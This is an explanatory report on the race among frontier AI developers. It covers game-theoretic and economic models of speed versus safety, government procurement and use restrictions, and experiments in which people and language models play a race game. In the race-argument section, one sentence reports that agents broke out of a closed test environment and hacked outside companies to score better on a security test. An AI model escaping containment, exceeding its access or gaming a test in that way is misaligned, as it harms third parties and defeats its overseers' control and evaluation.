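# Competition among AI developers and government use of their systems

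## What is the race between AI developers, and what has government to do with it?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models at a given time. One such model can write software, summarise legal files, answer medical questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, so a bank and an army may want the same one. "Frontier" describes a model's position relative to other models rather than a fixed level of ability. Geoffrey Gertz and Emily Kilcrease make this distinction in *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. A model that led the field two years ago may be an ordinary product today.

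AI developers are companies that train frontier models. The leading American developers are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, whose DeepMind unit makes Gemini; Meta; and xAI, which Elon Musk founded. Chinese developers include DeepSeek and Zhipu. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese AI trails American AI by about six to seven months.

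Private companies do not usually lead the early development of a technology with military uses. Gertz and Kilcrease compare AI with nuclear energy. The US government built the bomb in the Manhattan Project, and private firms entered civilian nuclear power only after the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. Companies are leading AI development while researchers are still learning what the systems can do and how they fail, so commercial incentives help decide what gets built and how quickly.

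Few firms can afford to compete. Training begins with pretraining, in which a model acquires its basic abilities by learning from a very large body of data. Pretraining runs on specialised chips in large data centres, and UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) describes it as the slowest and most expensive stage. ChinaTalk notes that each further step in capability takes a multiple of the computing power used for the previous step. Costs therefore grow much faster than capability.

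Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion in the same months of 2025, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), which draws on the company's filing for its stock-market listing in October 2026. This spending includes running Claude for customers, so it doesn't show what one model costs to train. The commitments for later years are far larger. Shawn Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, added up seven contracts for computing capacity and equipment and arrived at $630 billion. Anthropic cannot cancel 70 percent of that, and owes it regardless of how much customers buy. A company with such bills has to keep selling, which is hard to do with last year's model when a rival has a better one.

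### The race argument

*The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter by Markov Grey and Segerie (2025), describes competition as amplifying two kinds of risk, because it creates pressure to put systems into use before adequate testing. The first is misuse by people, such as cyberattacks or the design of pathogens. The second is misalignment, in which a system pursues something its makers did not intend. A small example of misalignment occurred in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents (models that act on a computer by themselves) broke out of a closed test environment and hacked at least two outside companies to score better on a security test (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

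A race here is a contest in which each developer speeds up because arriving first, or not falling behind, is worth more to it than the safety lost. Money and staff that go into speed cannot also go into safety. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn start from this trade-off in an economic model described in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. Each developer may prefer that everybody go slower, but none gains by slowing alone. Similarly, more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers signed a statement in July 2026 saying that every company and every country is under pressure not to slow down on its own, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

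Axios called the situation a prisoner's dilemma, the game theory term for a choice in which each party does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated than if neither did. Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose once between going slow and going fast, without seeing the other's choice. The numbers in the table are invented and represent how well each company does, counting its profit and market position minus the cost of hurried work. Higher numbers are better.

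| | B goes slow | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes slow** | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 0, B gets 10 |
| **A goes fast** | A gets 10, B gets 0 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

If developer B goes slow, developer A gets 10 by going fast and 6 by going slow. If B goes fast, A gets 4 by going fast and nothing by going slow. Going fast is better for A in both cases, and B reasons the same way, so both go fast and get 4 each when they could have had 6. Agreeing beforehand to go slow does not help much, because each gains by breaking its promise. A speed limit that binds every developer at once does help, because it takes the fast option away from both. With these payoffs, a company could sincerely ask the government to impose such a limit and keep racing until the government did.

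This table is useful but leaves out a good deal. In it, A and B choose only once, whereas real developers release model after model, and one that slows down can speed up again if its rival does not follow. Some matching of this kind does happen. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that when Anthropic promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside the company, OpenAI soon promised the same. Repetition helps less if developers cannot observe each other's training, or if one expects a lead so decisive that there will be no later round to punish it.

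The table also gives A and B identical positions, but a developer that is well ahead can give up some weeks without losing its place, while one that is behind may see a gamble on speed as its only chance. According to UA.News, Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next main model by at least six weeks in November 2026, though smaller research projects continued. The delay was short, but it is hard to reconcile with the strictest reading of the table, in which no developer ever slows alone. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's prospectus, concludes that Anthropic will not do much pacing by itself and expects to lose to its rivals if it does not automate its own research. A leader's motives for wanting a general slowdown are also open to question, because a limit that keeps every developer in its current position benefits the one in front.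 Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed that everyone slow down.

The table's most interesting omission is shared danger. In the table, a slow developer loses only business, but a catastrophe would hurt it too, whoever caused it. Suppose each developer that goes fast adds a danger that lowers both companies' payoffs by 3. If both go fast, each gets 4 minus 6, or −2. If A alone slows down, it gets 0 minus 3, or −3. A therefore still goes fast, and both companies end up with a loss, although they would get 6 each if both stayed slow. (Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors reach a similar result in their formal model.) If the danger from each fast developer is 5 instead, going fast against a slow rival brings 10 minus 5, or 5, which is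 less than the 6 from staying slow. Against a fast rival, going fast brings −6 and slowing down brings −5. Slowing down is now better in both cases, so the race stops without any rule.

With these numbers, the switch comes at 4. The argument therefore assumes that developers see a danger large enough to regret, but that their own share of the harm is too small to outweigh what they gain from speed. The calculation leaves out harm to the public, so a company can go fast even when the total harm to the world is many times larger than its own share.

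The remedy is usually called pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work and institutions can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), stresses that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. Pacing also differs from delaying a finished model's release for longer testing. ChinaTalk distinguishes the two because the developer can keep building more capable models in private during a release delay.

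### Customer, regulator and rival

Governments act on this race in three capacities, and any of them can push in either direction.

Governments buy access to AI models for their offices, intelligence services and armed forces, and the prospect of this revenue gives developers one more reason to hurry. But governments can also favor safer products. Gertz and Kilcrease expect governments and large businesses to be more averse to risk than ordinary consumers, and they recommend that governments use their purchases to signal demand for safe and secure systems. Whether a contract rewards care or speed depends on whether the agency insists on proof of reliability or takes whichever model scores highest.

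Regulators can slow AI developers by limiting what they may train, release or sell. In 2026, US export controls took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models out of use entirely for several weeks, as Fortune (2026) reported, and OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 after officials judged that it had similar capabilities. These measures restricted access to finished models but did not limit how fast developers could train new ones. At the end of November, no new law did so either, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article. In a statement on the New York State Assembly website (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws asked developers to agree among themselves to set up a pacing framework. Regulators can also speed up the race by making it easier to build new data centres or by helping developers sell abroad.

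Finally, governments compete with one another. American policy treats a lead over China as a matter of military and economic power, which makes officials reluctant to restrain their own companies. According to Alberto, President Trump answered the September proposal for a slowdown by saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* (2026) reports his warning that tighter safety rules could give China an advantage. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described the same proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI development. But rivalry can also give both governments a reason for restraint, since neither wants a system that its own side cannot control. Gertz and Kilcrease count both a lead over China and reliable, controllable AI among American security interests, and admit that the two can conflict.

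The race between firms and the race between states have different prizes, though they are easily confused, partly because the same two-by-two table seems to fit both. If Anthropic takes OpenAI's customers, OpenAI loses but the United States does not, since either company keeps the country ahead. The remedies differ even more. Congress could bind every developer in the United States with one statute, and courts could enforce it. No legislature has authority over both the United States and China, so limiting both would require an agreement that each side could verify and would continue to want to keep. A rule can therefore settle the contest among American firms without changing the contest with China. Developers and officials who cite China as the reason for not slowing down at home are making a separate claim about how Chinese developers would respond, and that claim needs its own evidence.

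### Where competition meets government use

Competition among developers also affects what governments can do with AI. A company with hundreds of billions of dollars in commitments has good reason to seek government contracts, which pay well and may last for years. If several companies offer models of roughly equal quality, a government that dislikes one supplier's terms can go to another.

Those terms are of two main kinds. A use restriction is a clause in a developer's contract or policy that forbids certain uses of its model. An "any lawful use" term lets the government use the model for anything the law does not forbid. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its technology for domestic mass surveillance (collecting and analysing data on a country's own residents in bulk, without individual suspicion) or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human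 decision on each attack. In response, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a finding that a supplier endangers national security, which bars it from certain contracts. OpenAI and Google were then reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had refused, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

The payoff table applies here with hardly any change, with "refuse" in place of "go slow" and "accept" in place of "go fast". Every developer might prefer that all of them refuse a certain use, but one that refuses alone loses the contract, and the government gets its system anyway. Nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI seem to have understood the problem this way, since they titled their letter against looser military terms "We Will Not Be Divided". The comparison assumes that the models are close substitutes.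 A developer with a clear lead can hold out for longer, and a government with only one supplier may have to accept its conditions. Gertz and Kilcrease also worry that a supplier that becomes too big to fail may weaken the government's power to protect national security.

Much depends on who decided that the government should use AI for a given purpose. A legislature can authorise a use by passing a statute that names the purpose and sets limits, after a debate that the public can follow. An agency can also buy a model out of its general budget and find purposes for it later. Suppose a tax office buys a model to draft letters, and a year later its staff use it to choose which households to audit. The legislature approved the budget, and perhaps no statute forbids the new use, but no elected body considered it. If the contract permits any lawful use, the office needs no further permission from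 the developer. A restriction in the contract might have prevented the new use, but a developer has a reason to leave the restriction out if a rival is waiting to take the contract.

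## Why would a developer that fears its own technology still hurry to build it?

Whether developers A and B raced depended on the invented numbers in their payoff table. Researchers have tried to derive such payoffs from the value of a head start, the danger that speed adds, and the share of that danger that falls on the company responsible. In most of their models, a developer can sincerely fear the technology and still hurry to build it. The models differ in how much of the hurry comes from the prize for arriving first, and in one of them, companies hold back too much under some conditions.

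### An early model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Precautions lower a team's score, so a less capable team can beat a more capable one by taking fewer of them.

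A team receives a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. The number *e* measures enmity, from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, itself included. Armstrong and colleagues thought this close to the real position at the time, since research groups knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. The teams know only that capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and some maximum, μ. If a team trims its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Each extra win is worth *s* × *e* to it, which is the chance that the AI works times how much the team minds a rival having it. On the other side, the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway (with *n* teams), and in those cases it has made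 its own victory more dangerous by ε. It stops trimming when the gain equals the loss:

*s* × *e* / μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ / (*e* × *n*)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With μ = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams each choose a safety of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, each chooses one fifth, and the chance rises to 80 percent. Each team is less likely to win when it has more rivals, so it has less to lose by making its own victory riskier. If μ rises to 2, two teams choose complete safety, because skill now decides the race and carelessness gains them little.

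Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that information about capabilities can raise the risk of disaster. If every team knows every team's capability, the leader cuts safety only enough to keep the runner-up from trying to overtake it. The leader's safety level equals its lead divided by *e*, the enmity between teams, so at full enmity a team that is ahead by 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.2 and runs an 80 percent risk of disaster. Averaged over all possible leads, the chance of disaster for two teams is 67 percent, compared with 50 percent when no team knows any team's capability. The risk is higher because teams that know each other's capabilities can tell when the race is close, and the leader then takes less care.

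*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, traced part of this result to the assumption that the team with even the slightest edge is certain to win. If luck also matters, so that a small lead only improves the odds, open information often makes the race safer than private information does, because teams that learn they are far apart compete less. The paper also dropped the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. The danger then rises for most plausible settings, because the losers tend to be weaker teams that cut more corners, and every team leaves some of the safety work to the others.

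### Dividing a budget between speed and safety

In Armstrong's model, a team that chooses more safety gives up only speed. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead gives each company a limited budget to divide between speed and safety. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means systems that could do a wide range of mental work at or beyond human level. Spending on speed raises a company's chance of reaching AGI first, and spending on safety lowers the chance that AGI ends in catastrophe.

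Their main result is that total spending on speed rises when a fixed pool of industry resources is divided among more companies. If one company owned the whole pool, moving a million dollars from safety to speed would only make the technology arrive sooner. If five companies shared the pool, a company that moved the same amount would also take some of the chance of winning from the other four. That benefits the company but not the industry as a whole, since somebody wins in any case.

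The model also has a critical market size. A company can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the market is smaller than this. In a larger market the expected value is negative, yet companies still race. Some invented numbers show why this is rational. Suppose the winner gets 12 if all goes well, every company loses 20 in a catastrophe, and the chance of catastrophe is 50 percent whoever wins. Winning is then worth half of 12 minus half of 20, which is −4. If a rival wins, the company gets no prize and still faces the catastrophe, so it expects −10. The company would prefer that nobody built the system, which is worth 0, but it can only compete for the −4 or accept the −10. If the chance of catastrophe were 30 percent, as it might be with fewer companies and more spending on safety, winning would be worth +2.4.

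Dziuda gives the same explanation in a UChicago Harris (2026) account of the research. She and Bueno de Mesquita both work at Harris, which is a public policy school. A chief executive could therefore be sincere both in warning of disaster and in raising billions to build the system.

The effect of extra money on safety also depends on the critical size. Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner. With few companies in the market, it can also make the outcome safer, because they can afford to work on safety as well as speed, but above the critical size it makes the outcome more dangerous. Limiting every developer's access to chips would therefore have different effects in an industry of two and an industry of ten, although the theory is too abstract to give the number at which the effect reverses. Policies proposed on the basis of this result include mergers and a cautious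 public developer.

### What a month is worth

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to measure how much each motive contributes. Gan models a takeoff period that begins with an AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three developers each divide their computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. At full speed, half of that power goes to capability research and 5 percent to safety research, and the takeoff period lasts 18 months. Each developer fixes its research share at the start. A catastrophe at any one developer destroys the value of all three.

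The model measures danger as a hazard, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs if none has occurred yet. The hazard rises as models become more capable and as they improve faster, and it falls as safety knowledge builds up. A year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36 percent of what it would have been. A slower developer therefore reaches the most dangerous stage knowing more, but it also spends longer exposed to the systems it already has. With Gan's numbers, the extra knowledge reduces the risk by more than the longer exposure adds. If safety research produced nothing in the extra months, delay would only add danger, and even developers acting together would have no reason to slow down.

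Two of the three pressures against delay are discounting and the contest for a commercial prize. Discounting means money is worth more the sooner it comes, and Gan sets the rate at 3 percent a year, or 0.25 percent a month. In the contest, each month of head start improves a developer's odds of winning. At the racing speed, this adds 2.5 percent of the developer's expected payoff for each month saved, ten times as much as discounting.

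The remaining pressure is the hazard externality, the part of the danger added by one developer's speed that falls on others and so does not restrain it. Economists use "externality" for any cost that a decision imposes on people who did not make it, such as the smoke from a factory. With three equal developers, each bears a third of the loss that its speed causes within the industry. The other two bear the rest. (The model leaves out harm to everyone else.)

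These figures determine how much a month's delay must reduce the danger before a racing developer will accept it. The developer loses 2.75 percent of its expected payoff by giving up the month. It bears only a third of the danger, so the delay must cut the industry's total hazard by three times 2.75, or about 8.3 percentage points. If a common rule, a limit that binds every developer at once, delayed all three by a month, nobody's odds of winning would change. The developers would lose only the 0.25 percent from discounting, and together they bear all the danger, so they would accept the delay for a cut of 0.25 points, one thirty-third of what each demands when racing. The table gives the required cut for four arrangements. The 37 months comes from Gan's formula for arrival times, and the other figures are his.

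| Arrangement | Cut in hazard needed to accept a month's delay (points) | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Race, but each bears all the danger it adds | 2.75 | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No prize for speed, danger still shared | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

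The research shares differ far more than the arrival dates do. Getting through the takeoff period takes a fixed total of research, whatever the speed. Gan assumes an elasticity of one half, so that quadrupling the computing power used for research only doubles the research done. Computing power doubles every six months, and research capacity therefore doubles every year. If a developer puts *x* percent of its computing power into capability research, its arrival time *T*, in months, satisfies

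2^(*T*/12) = 1 + √(50/*x*) × (2^(18/12) − 1)

Suppose the developer halves the share of its computing power used for research, from 50 percent to 25 percent. The square root of 50/25 is 1.414, and 2^(18/12) − 1 is 1.828. Their product is 2.586, and adding 1 gives 3.586 for the right-hand side. Twelve times the base-2 logarithm of 3.586 is 22.1 months, a delay of about four months from the original 18. The delay is this short because half the computing power still does 71 percent of the research, and chips that arrive later make up much of the shortfall.

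With a research share of 0.06 percent, the formula gives the common rule's takeoff period of 69 months. Over that time computing power would grow almost 2,900-fold, while next to none of it went into building better models. It's hard to see who would keep paying for that growth. Gan lists as one of the model's limits the assumption that computing power grows regardless of what developers choose, and the 69-month figure depends heavily on it. A more modest version of the common rule, which can delay arrival by at most a year, gives a research share of 7.7 percent, a takeoff period of 30 months and a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.

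### One careful developer, many rivals, or no secrets

If one developer alone drops to the 0.06 percent share, its two rivals slow from 50 percent to 35. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the improvement that a common rule would bring. Most of the drop comes from the careful developer's own work becoming safer. If the rivals had not slowed down, the model's formula would put the chance at about 61 percent, so their response accounts for only about four points of the drop.

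Rivals may even respond to a developer's restraint by speeding up. In Gan's model, when one of three roughly equal developers slows down slightly, the others also slow down if the prize for leading is more than three times what a loser keeps, and speed up if it is less. UChicago Harris reports a more hopeful result from the model of speed and safety budgets, in which competitors should slow down when one company convincingly commits to caution. Since either response is possible in theory, a developer can't assume that rivals will match its restraint.

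Adding developers makes the race faster in Gan's baseline. Two developers put 11 percent of their computing power into capability research, three put in 50 percent, and four put in 95 percent, the most possible because the model reserves 5 percent for safety. The chance of catastrophe rises from 53 percent with two developers to 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors reach a similar conclusion with a different model. Theirs divides a fixed pool of computing power among developers, while in Gan's each newcomer brings its own. But individual developers in Gan's model can slow down as others enter if each adds its own fixed danger instead of sharing a fixed total, although the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated. In Armstrong's model, extra teams can reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great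 deal, because the winner is then more likely to be a strong team that doesn't need to take shortcuts.

Requiring more safety work has a disappointing effect when developers are racing. If every developer must spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety instead of 5, the chance of catastrophe falls to 54 percent, but developers also raise their capability research to 75 percent because each month saved now carries less danger.

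Gan finds, surprisingly, that open source would remove both reasons for racing. If every developer publishes its capability findings immediately, they all work from the same frontier and none can get ahead. Each developer's research also moves every other developer's frontier, so a developer that speeds up progress bears the full danger of doing so. The developers therefore slow to the pace of the common rule without being ordered to.

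This works only if developers publish everything immediately. A developer that publishes six months late keeps a six-month head start, and one that holds some research back again has a private reason to hurry. Published findings also reach foreign rivals, whom the model leaves out. The companies that release models openly today do not meet these conditions, so the result can't justify their releases.

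### How far to trust the numbers

Gan's 75 percent chance of catastrophe is a judgment by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and comes from a worked example. Gan treats it as the upper end of a range and repeats the main calculations at 25 percent. At that lower figure, a common rule still cuts the chance of catastrophe to about 4 percent, but a racing developer considers a month's delay about 7 times as bad as it would under the common rule, instead of 33 times.

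Gan also chose the strength of the contest rather than measuring it. Gan assumed that racing developers put half their computing power into research, then set the contest strength that would make them do so. At that speed, a month's delay cuts the total hazard by 8.3 points. Discounting and the hazard externality together explain why a developer would refuse a cut of up to 0.75 points, and Gan attributes everything above that to the contest. The contest's share of the gap between those prices, which Gan puts at about 94 percent, is therefore largely a consequence of the assumed speed.

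The fitted strength of the contest is not absurd, since it gives a developer a year ahead of two level rivals a 55 percent chance of winning the prize, compared with a third if all three are level. But the results are sensitive to it. If the contest were half as strong, the developers would use 8 percent of their computing power for research and take more than 29 months. At twice the strength, the research share would reach its 95 percent limit.

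A developer might also race because it thinks the danger is small. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 10 percent, a month's delay would be worth 0.63 points in Gan's model. That is below 0.75, so developers would go at least as fast as in the baseline even with no prize for speed. Surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites have medians of 5 to 10 percent, although he argues that the figure for a full-speed takeoff should be higher than a general estimate. We therefore can't infer from a company's speed alone whether it is racing because of strong competition despite its fears or because it thinks the danger is small. The contest matters most for executives who believe the high figures, and their public warnings are weak evidence of what they believe when they set a budget.

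Even if we accept the inputs, how much blame falls on the contest and how much on the hazard externality depends on which we remove first. Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule, but removing it after the externality closes only 39 percent. The average of the two is 65 percent, and it falls to 44 percent when the assumed chance of catastrophe is 25 percent. I would not single out either pressure as the real cause, because they multiply each other. A developer that bears a third of the danger acts as if every private gain from speed, including the better odds of winning, were three times as large.

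In Gan's model, as in the payoff table, each developer chooses only once. Gan notes that in a model by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, two firms choose their pace as they go, and they will not race forever if the risk is high enough.

### Reasons for a developer to hold back

In all these models, safety work slows development. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses the common term "alignment tax" for the time and computing power that safety work takes away from development. But much safety work also improves the product. A model that follows instructions reliably and doesn't leak its users' files is easier to sell, especially to the large businesses and governments that Gertz and Kilcrease expect to be risk-averse.

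*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that for many kinds of accidents, spending on safety is hard to separate from spending on quality, so fierce competition should produce a good deal of it. A company that sells a faulty coding assistant loses customers to its rivals and may also lose a lawsuit. Competition should do much less to prevent rare catastrophes, because preventing them takes long-term research and companies in a race are rewarded for short-term results. Customers also cannot easily tell a one-in-a-thousand risk of disaster from a one-in-a-million risk, and a company doesn't build a reputation by avoiding something that has never happened.

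Customers also slow developers more directly, because every chip that answers a customer's question is unavailable for research, although the money it earns may pay for more chips later. Gan's model leaves customer revenue out of the developers' payoff, which is why four racing developers in it can end up reserving no computing power for customers. A real developer that owes hundreds of billions of dollars for computing capacity has to sell something while it races.

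*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) gives the most developed reason to expect caution, which is that a company can let its rival go first and learn from what happens. In the paper's model, two companies each have a product that may be unsafe. Each can release its product now, or test it privately for one period and then decide. A release reveals for certain whether the product is safe, and the company can withdraw it if it is not. The two products may share faults because developers build them in similar ways. A company that releases early keeps more than half of the market if its rival follows.

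Suppose the companies' products are either all safe or all unsafe, and the chance that they are unsafe is 60 percent. Releasing an unsafe product costs as much in liability as a safe product earns in one period. Private testing catches 80 percent of unsafe products, and a company that releases early keeps 55 percent of the later market. The formulas of Choi and colleagues give one company the following expected payoffs, where 1 is the profit from selling a safe product to the whole market for one period.

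| | Rival releases now | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Company releases now** | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| **Company waits** | 0.18 | 0.09 |

Each company does better by waiting, whatever its rival does, so both wait and get 0.09, although each would have got 0.10 if both had released. This is a prisoner's dilemma, as in the race, but here it leads both companies to delay instead of hurry. Each would like the other to try the technology first, and competition makes both release later than would be best for their combined profits.

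The race returns when private testing is good enough, because a company then learns little from its rival's release. If testing is perfect and the products have a 52 percent chance of being unsafe, a company that releases alone without testing expects to lose 0.04. If early movers keep 60 percent of the later market, the head start is worth 0.048, so both companies release at once, although both would do better by testing first. If they keep 55 percent, the head start is worth only 0.024, which does not justify releasing alone. But two companies that release together split the market and the loss, so each expects to lose only 0.02. Each therefore releases only if it expects the other to. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by the fear of missing out. A public promise to wait might stop it if the rival believed the promise.

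Liability can correct part of the problem. Choi and colleagues calculate what share of the harm a company should pay for so that the best decision for the company is also the best for society. If consumers gain $3 for every $1 of company profit, the company receives a quarter of the total benefit, so it should bear a quarter of the harm. If it pays less, it releases too readily, and if it pays more, it holds back products that people would be better off having. Even the right share does not remove the advantage of moving first, so two companies that are liable for it can still release too early. After a catastrophe, the damages would also likely exceed everything the company owns, and no court could collect the excess.

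The case for waiting is strongest for ordinary products with faults that someone can find and fix. It assumes that a company can withdraw an unsafe system after one period and that its rival will survive to learn from the failure. The catastrophe Gan describes destroys every developer's stake, so nobody is left to benefit from the lesson. Choi and colleagues also study when companies release a product, and a developer that delays a release can still train its next model at full speed.

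## What evidence is there that competition makes developers less careful?

Models of the race predict that a developer can rush even when it fears its technology, but these predictions depend on assumed payoffs. Researchers have since had people, and then language models, play a small game designed to resemble the race. There is also a record of developers' promises, tests and delays.

### A race game with people

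In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and 340 of them finished. Each played a company racing against one other participant. In every round, both players chose, without seeing the other's choice, between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth on it had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. Whoever had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

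Choosing Unsafe also earned a company more points in each round. The two companies divided 4 points in proportion to their speed, and a company that chose Safe then lost 1 point for its precautions. Two companies that both chose Safe therefore earned 1 point each, and two that both chose Unsafe earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Safe company earned 0.6 and the Unsafe company 2.4.

At the end, the winner, or both players in a tie, could suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. In the 90 percent group, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 45 percent chance of losing those earnings.

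The table applies these rules to a race of ten rounds and gives the points each player can expect.

| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always choose Safe | 60 each | 60 each | 60 each |
| Both always choose Unsafe | 63 each | 28 each | 7 each |
| One player chooses Unsafe once, the rival never does | 110 and 9.6 | 105 and 9.6 | 101 and 9.6 |

Even at the highest risk, a player who chooses Unsafe once against a careful rival wins the whole prize, with a 9 percent chance of losing it. If both players choose Unsafe in every round at that risk, they can expect 7 points each instead of 60. At the lowest risk there is hardly a dilemma, since two reckless players do slightly better than two careful ones.

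Before collecting any data, the researchers registered a prediction that people would choose Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent. But from the second round on, participants in both groups chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time. The researchers had also predicted that people's attitude to risk, measured with a separate gambling task, would influence how often they chose Unsafe, but found no such link.

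The researchers added the 10 percent group afterwards, and its members chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. The gap is about a third of a standard deviation, which is small to moderate. However, 69 percent of this group came from South Africa, compared with 23 percent of the 60 percent group. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant in a round-by-round analysis that controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

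The finding in the title comes from patterns that Fernández Domingos and Han looked for after their predictions had failed. The clearest pattern is that players copied their rivals. Among players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were 83 percent higher if the rival had just chosen Unsafe, which would raise a 50 percent chance to 65 percent. A second analysis, which allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, gave an increase in the odds of only 33 percent, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

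The evidence on falling behind is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were 34 percent higher for each step they were behind. If position had no effect, a difference at least that large would appear by chance about 5 percent of the time. When the analysis left out each player's first choice, the effect was smaller and that probability was 11 percent. The published coefficients also imply that the pattern reverses for players who had just chosen Unsafe, whose odds of doing so again were 16 to 19 percent lower for each step behind. At most, the data suggest that falling behind makes careful players more likely to choose Unsafe, and another experiment would need to confirm even that.

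A player's position in the race also depends partly on earlier choices, because choosing Unsafe moves a player ahead faster. Fernández Domingos and Han therefore caution that their estimates are associations and do not isolate causes, although they use the word "drive" in their title to link falling behind to unsafe development. More important for the question here, every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how often people would have chosen Unsafe without one.

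### The same game with language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game under the same rules, each against a copy of itself.

In the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22 percent, Claude Opus 5 33 percent and GPT-5.4-nano 54 percent. Three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent. Human players averaged 56 percent, but individuals varied across nearly the whole scale, while most of the models stayed within a narrow range. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of play into eleven common patterns. Human players used all eleven, and Claude Opus 5 used only two.

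The models also differed in what influenced their choices. Gemini 3 Flash chose Unsafe every time when the maximum risk was 10 percent and 54 percent of the time when it was 90 percent, so its choices changed much more with risk than people's did. The rival's last move was the best predictor of the next choice for both people and Claude Sonnet 5, but the gap between the players mattered most for GPT-5-nano.

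Pham and colleagues also ran races of three to five companies with two small OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 percent of the time when it was leading and 33 percent when it was last, which fits the idea that falling behind encourages risk-taking. GPT-5.4-nano hardly varied, at 84 and 87 percent. GPT-5-nano's pattern reversed when the instructions described the company's executive as more willing to take risks, probably because a company that keeps choosing Unsafe ends up in front. Adding competitors did not steadily increase recklessness. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16 percent of the time with three companies, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five.

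It isn't clear that the models understood the game. The researchers tested comprehension in another small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22 percent of the time. Changing the description of the executive from the most cautious to the boldest raised the rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. These results are better evidence of how models follow instructions than of how a company would behave under competition.

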